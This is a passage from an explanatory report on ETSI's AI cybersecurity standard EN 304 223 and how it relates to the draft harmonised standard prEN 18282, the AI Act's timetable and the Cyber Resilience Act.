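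The guide also gives the recommendations more weight than "should" might suggest. Organisations are to follow them "unless they are not appropriate", for example because of the type of model they use. The guide also explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high risks, to once a year, for low ones. But it is only informative, so companies can meet the provisions in other ways, and it expressly leaves out how to verify that they have.

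TS 104 216 is supposed to fill that gap. In the standard, ETSI refers to it in the present tense, saying it "provides guidance" on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. But it was still in development a month later, and it was not among the committee's known publications at the end of May 2026. Until ETSI publishes it, assessors have to decide for themselves what evidence is enough, so certificates from different assessors may not mean the same thing.

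ETSI also said in its January announcement that the forthcoming TR 104 159 would apply the standard's principles to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, but the published report contains no requirements.

### Reception and use in 2026

Much of the public comment on the standard comes from organisations that helped to write it or want to promote it. In ETSI's January announcement, Cadzow said the work meant organisations could have "full confidence" in the resilience and security of AI systems. However, provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard includes a warning that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation has applied controls.

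There is little evidence that companies use the standard. National standards organisations were obliged to adopt it, so their adoptions do not show that companies changed their practices. In its May 2026 article, ETSI listed many contributors but did not name a company that had adopted the standard or been certified against it. ETSI also reported that it had mapped the requirements to AI security guidance from NIST and Singapore, which could make the standard easier to use outside Europe.

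The British government is the most active promoter of EN 304 223. The British trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that DSIT wanted to broaden adoption across industry and would soon update its own code to match the European Standard. The government had promised such an update in January 2025, but its page for the code still did not record one in May 2026. Since the provisions are nearly identical, a company that follows the British code already meets most of EN 304 223.

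## What part does the committee play in AI Act standards alongside JTC 21?

TC SAI has no formal part in writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. The Commission made CEN and CENELEC responsible for the standards, which their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts. But the Commission also told the two organisations to use ETSI's work, and ETSI's EN 304 223 partly overlaps with the cybersecurity standard that JTC 21 is still finishing.

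### What the Commission's requests say about ETSI

The European Commission's draft request of December 2022 required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI while preparing their work programme and to try to agree on how ETSI would contribute. ETSI could contribute to the cybersecurity standard, the security aspects of the other nine subjects, and any specifications for particular sectors. If the three organisations could not agree, the work programme had to give the reasons.

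The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the 2023 request after the AI Act had become law and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. It covers the same ten subjects and is again addressed only to CEN and CENELEC. Their standards must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", notably on cybersecurity, sector-specific specifications, and testing and validation procedures for high-risk AI systems. The 2022 draft did not link ETSI with testing. CEN and CENELEC must also "endeavour to establish appropriate modes of cooperation" with ETSI and report to the Commission every three months on how they have taken its work into account.

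The 2022 draft was about ETSI's participation, while the 2025 request is mainly about its publications. This gives TC SAI a reason to finish documents early, since JTC 21 can only take account of existing texts. The obligation to do so is weak, however, because CEN and CENELEC judge what is appropriate and no longer have to give reasons in the work programme if they and ETSI fail to agree.

ETSI had several relevant documents ready when the Commission issued the new request. In April 2025, TC SAI had completed TS 104 223, which became EN 304 223. In May it added the implementation guide and TR 104 065, which compares the AI Act with ETSI's work programme but contains no requirements for JTC 21 to adopt. TS 104 008, which ETSI published in January 2026, is more relevant to the Commission's interest in testing. It covers continuous conformity assessment, where assessors check a system repeatedly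 during use instead of once before release. This could suit AI systems that keep learning after they reach the market, which the Commission wants the standards to cover. TS 104 008 is not among TC SAI's known publications, so another ETSI committee probably wrote it.

### Working Group 5 and ETSI's lack of a vote

JTC 21's Working Group 5, "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", is responsible for the cybersecurity standard. Its draft, prEN 18282, is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The prefix "pr" means that the European Standard is still provisional. The draft's foreword credits JTC 21 and Working Group 5 and does not mention ETSI.

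ETSI cannot vote on the draft. CEN submitted it to its members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, for an enquiry, which combines public consultation with a vote. An ETSI member can influence the text only through one of these bodies, by seeking a place as an expert or commenting in the national consultation. The UK is one of the 34 countries, so the British experts behind EN 304 223 also have this route. The consultations are open to all interested parties, according to slides on JTC 21 published by the Council of the EU. Germany's national body, DIN, took comments on its edition of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), until 15 July 2026.

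Those comments may not affect the first version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up JTC 21's work. If an enquiry has a positive result, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the standard's next version. ETSI's procedure for requested standards does not let a committee put off technical comments in this way. If CEN and CENELEC use the measure for prEN 18282, anyone who wanted more of ETSI's work in the first version had to get it included before the enquiry opened in May 2026.

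Outsiders can't easily tell how much of ETSI's work Working Group 5 has used. The group's draft has an informative annex on related standards and a bibliography, either of which could mention ETSI's documents. But it has no normative references, which are outside documents that a company must apply to conform. A provider will therefore be able to follow the finished standard without consulting EN 304 223.

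The Commission's rules discourage such references. Under the 2025 request, a clause that only points to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements addressed there. If Working Group 5 had written only "follow EN 304 223" in a clause, that clause would have given providers no presumption of conformity. ETSI's requirements can gain legal effect under this request only if JTC 21 writes them into its own text, where readers may not recognise their source.

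The quarterly reports should show the Commission what JTC 21 has taken from ETSI. The public has less information, and the lack of openness extends beyond ETSI's role. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations that develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

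### EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 compared

The two documents overlap less than their titles suggest.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | ETSI's own initiative | Commission request |
| Status | Adopted in December 2025 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| AI systems | AI systems in general, apart from academic research systems that nobody will deploy | High-risk systems; use for other systems is optional |
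| Security measures | Specific to AI and conventional | Specific to AI only |
| Roles | Five stakeholder groups, with notes relating them to the AI Act | The AI Act's roles |
| Data poisoning | Documented data sources and data checks | Prevention, detection, response, resolution, control and testing |
| Mapping to Article 15(5) | None | Annex ZA |
| Length | 16 pages | 55 pages |

Working Group 5's draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as the security of servers, networks and ordinary software, to existing standards and practice, although it still matters to an AI system. EN 304 223 covers both conventional and AI-specific measures. It has principles on infrastructure and the supply chain, and two requirements on disposing of data and models. The draft has no separate clause on disposal.

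The draft takes its definition of an AI system from Article 3 of the AI Act. Working Group 5 made two small wording changes to fit the drafting rules for standards, dropping an "a" and replacing "may" with "can", and added a note that not every AI system can adapt after deployment. Under the 2025 request, a harmonised standard must not contradict the Act's definitions, and its foreword and legal annex must explain any difference in wording. ETSI did not have to follow these rules when it wrote EN 304 223, and some of that standard's terms differ from the Act's. An "operator" in the AI Act and the draft can be a provider, a product manufacturer, a deployer, an importer or a distributor, whereas a "system operator" in EN 304 223 is an organisation that deploys or maintains the system.

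The gap is widest on attacks specific to AI. Article 15(5) lists five of them: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for each. Working Group 5 built the core of its draft on this list, with a clause for each of the five, divided under the same five verbs.

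Suppose a bank trains a model to assess loan applications, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use, and an attacker slips false repayment records into the training data. A bank following EN 304 223 would have recorded where its data came from and checked it. If the checks missed the false records, the standard's general duties on testing and incident plans would apply, but it has no provisions on how to deal with a model that has already learned from poisoned data. The draft covers that situation in separate clauses on responding to the attack, resolving it and limiting its effects. Another clause covers testing how well a system resists poisoning.

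The draft also defines data poisoning broadly enough to include data that a system retrieves while in use. Planting a false document in a chatbot's database could therefore count as data poisoning, even though nobody retrains the model. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that none of EN 304 223's provisions mentions. But its treatment of generative AI looks thin, since the clause on threats to these models is about a page long, compared with two or three pages for data poisoning.

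The draft is meant to contain "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, and its chapter on testing has a clause on acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 has nothing comparable, and TS 104 216, which is supposed to provide an assessment method, has been slow to appear. The difference may be smaller in practice, because one of the draft's opening principles lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. Assessors would still have to decide which justifications are good enough.

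### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

National bodies had to adopt EN 304 223, just as they will have to adopt JTC 21's finished standard, EN 18282. But ETSI wrote EN 304 223 on its own initiative, so it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

EN 304 223 would not qualify as it stands, even if the Commission wanted to use it. Each standard written for the 2025 request must refer to that request and include an annex showing which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act and what the standard leaves uncovered. EN 304 223 has neither the reference nor the annex. The Commission also asked for objectively verifiable criteria and workable ways of assessing compliance where applicable, and many of EN 304 223's provisions are too open-ended to provide them.

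EN 304 223 can still help providers of high-risk AI systems. No cybersecurity standard yet gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so a provider preparing now has to show in some other way that its system is secure. It could use EN 304 223 to organise its threat assessment, access permissions, logs and supplier checks, then add its own measures against the attacks listed in Article 15(5). It would include the records in its technical documentation.

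Once EN 18282 is available, EN 304 223 could cover part of the conventional security that the new standard leaves out. But it would compete with established information security standards, which many companies already follow and auditors know better.

### The timetable in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

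CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of 31 August 2025, which the Commission had set only ten weeks earlier, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By 21 October 2026, when the Parliament's research service last updated that timeline, CEN and CENELEC had completed one of the requested harmonised standards, EN 18286 on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 is therefore the first standard to carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

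CEN submitted the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC have not announced the result of the enquiry, and a negative one would make that date very hard to meet.

After publication, the Commission still has to review the text before citing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, EN 18282 would be cited in spring 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk rules apply. That is a short time for a company to change how it builds and tests a system, though many will have started from the draft. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned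 publication date, so even a modest delay could force the Commission to extend it again.

### The Cyber Resilience Act request

ETSI has a much larger role under the Cyber Resilience Act than under the AI Act. In February 2025, the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards under that law (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). More than 30 standards are in preparation. The first, on general cybersecurity principles, appeared on 18 November 2026. ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 others in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*).

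The request for Cyber Resilience Act standards is the kind ETSI had in mind when it turned its industry group into a committee, but TC SAI does not seem to have a significant part in it. None of the committee's known publications is such a standard. The Commission's examples of products the standards cover include smart locks, routers, microprocessors, operating systems, browsers and password managers, which are closer to the field of TC CYBER, ETSI's general cybersecurity committee.

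The request could nevertheless give ETSI an indirect influence on AI Act compliance. Many high-risk AI systems are also products with digital elements, so they have to meet both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A manufacturer could use ETSI's standards for much of that work, but it would still have to deal with attacks such as data poisoning, which standards for routers and browsers are unlikely to cover.

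### One committee, or ETSI's finished work?

The best argument for leaving AI Act standards to JTC 21 is that the standards depend on each other. The Commission asked for "one system" of standards with a common set of terms. Cybersecurity has to fit with risk management and with accuracy and robustness, which are in the same article of the Act. The draft therefore feeds security risks into the risk management process that the provider already runs for the whole AI system, instead of creating a separate one. If ETSI had written the cybersecurity standard, two organisations with different members and procedures would have had to agree on every shared term. The confusion over "operator" suggests that this might have been difficult.

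The main argument for using ETSI's work is that it would save time. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 five months before prEN 18282 reached its enquiry, and national bodies in more than 30 countries have already reviewed the text. But ETSI was fast largely because it took over a finished British code and did not have to match it to the AI Act. EN 304 223 lacks much of what delayed Working Group 5, such as criteria for testing and a clause for each attack. If the Commission had sent ETSI the request in 2023, TC SAI would have had to do that work too, and nothing in its record shows that it would have finished sooner.

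The case for ETSI's text is stronger on conventional security, because JTC 21 has left that subject out and providers of high-risk systems need guidance on it before December 2027. CEN and CENELEC could recommend EN 304 223 for this purpose in an informative annex, which would take little drafting and would not affect the legal mapping.

The Commission may also give outside work a larger role. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the EU's rules on standards. These would allow wider use of external technical specifications under defined conditions and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). ETSI might have a more direct opening in standards for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act provides for harmonised standards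 here too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, so it had not yet chosen who would write them.
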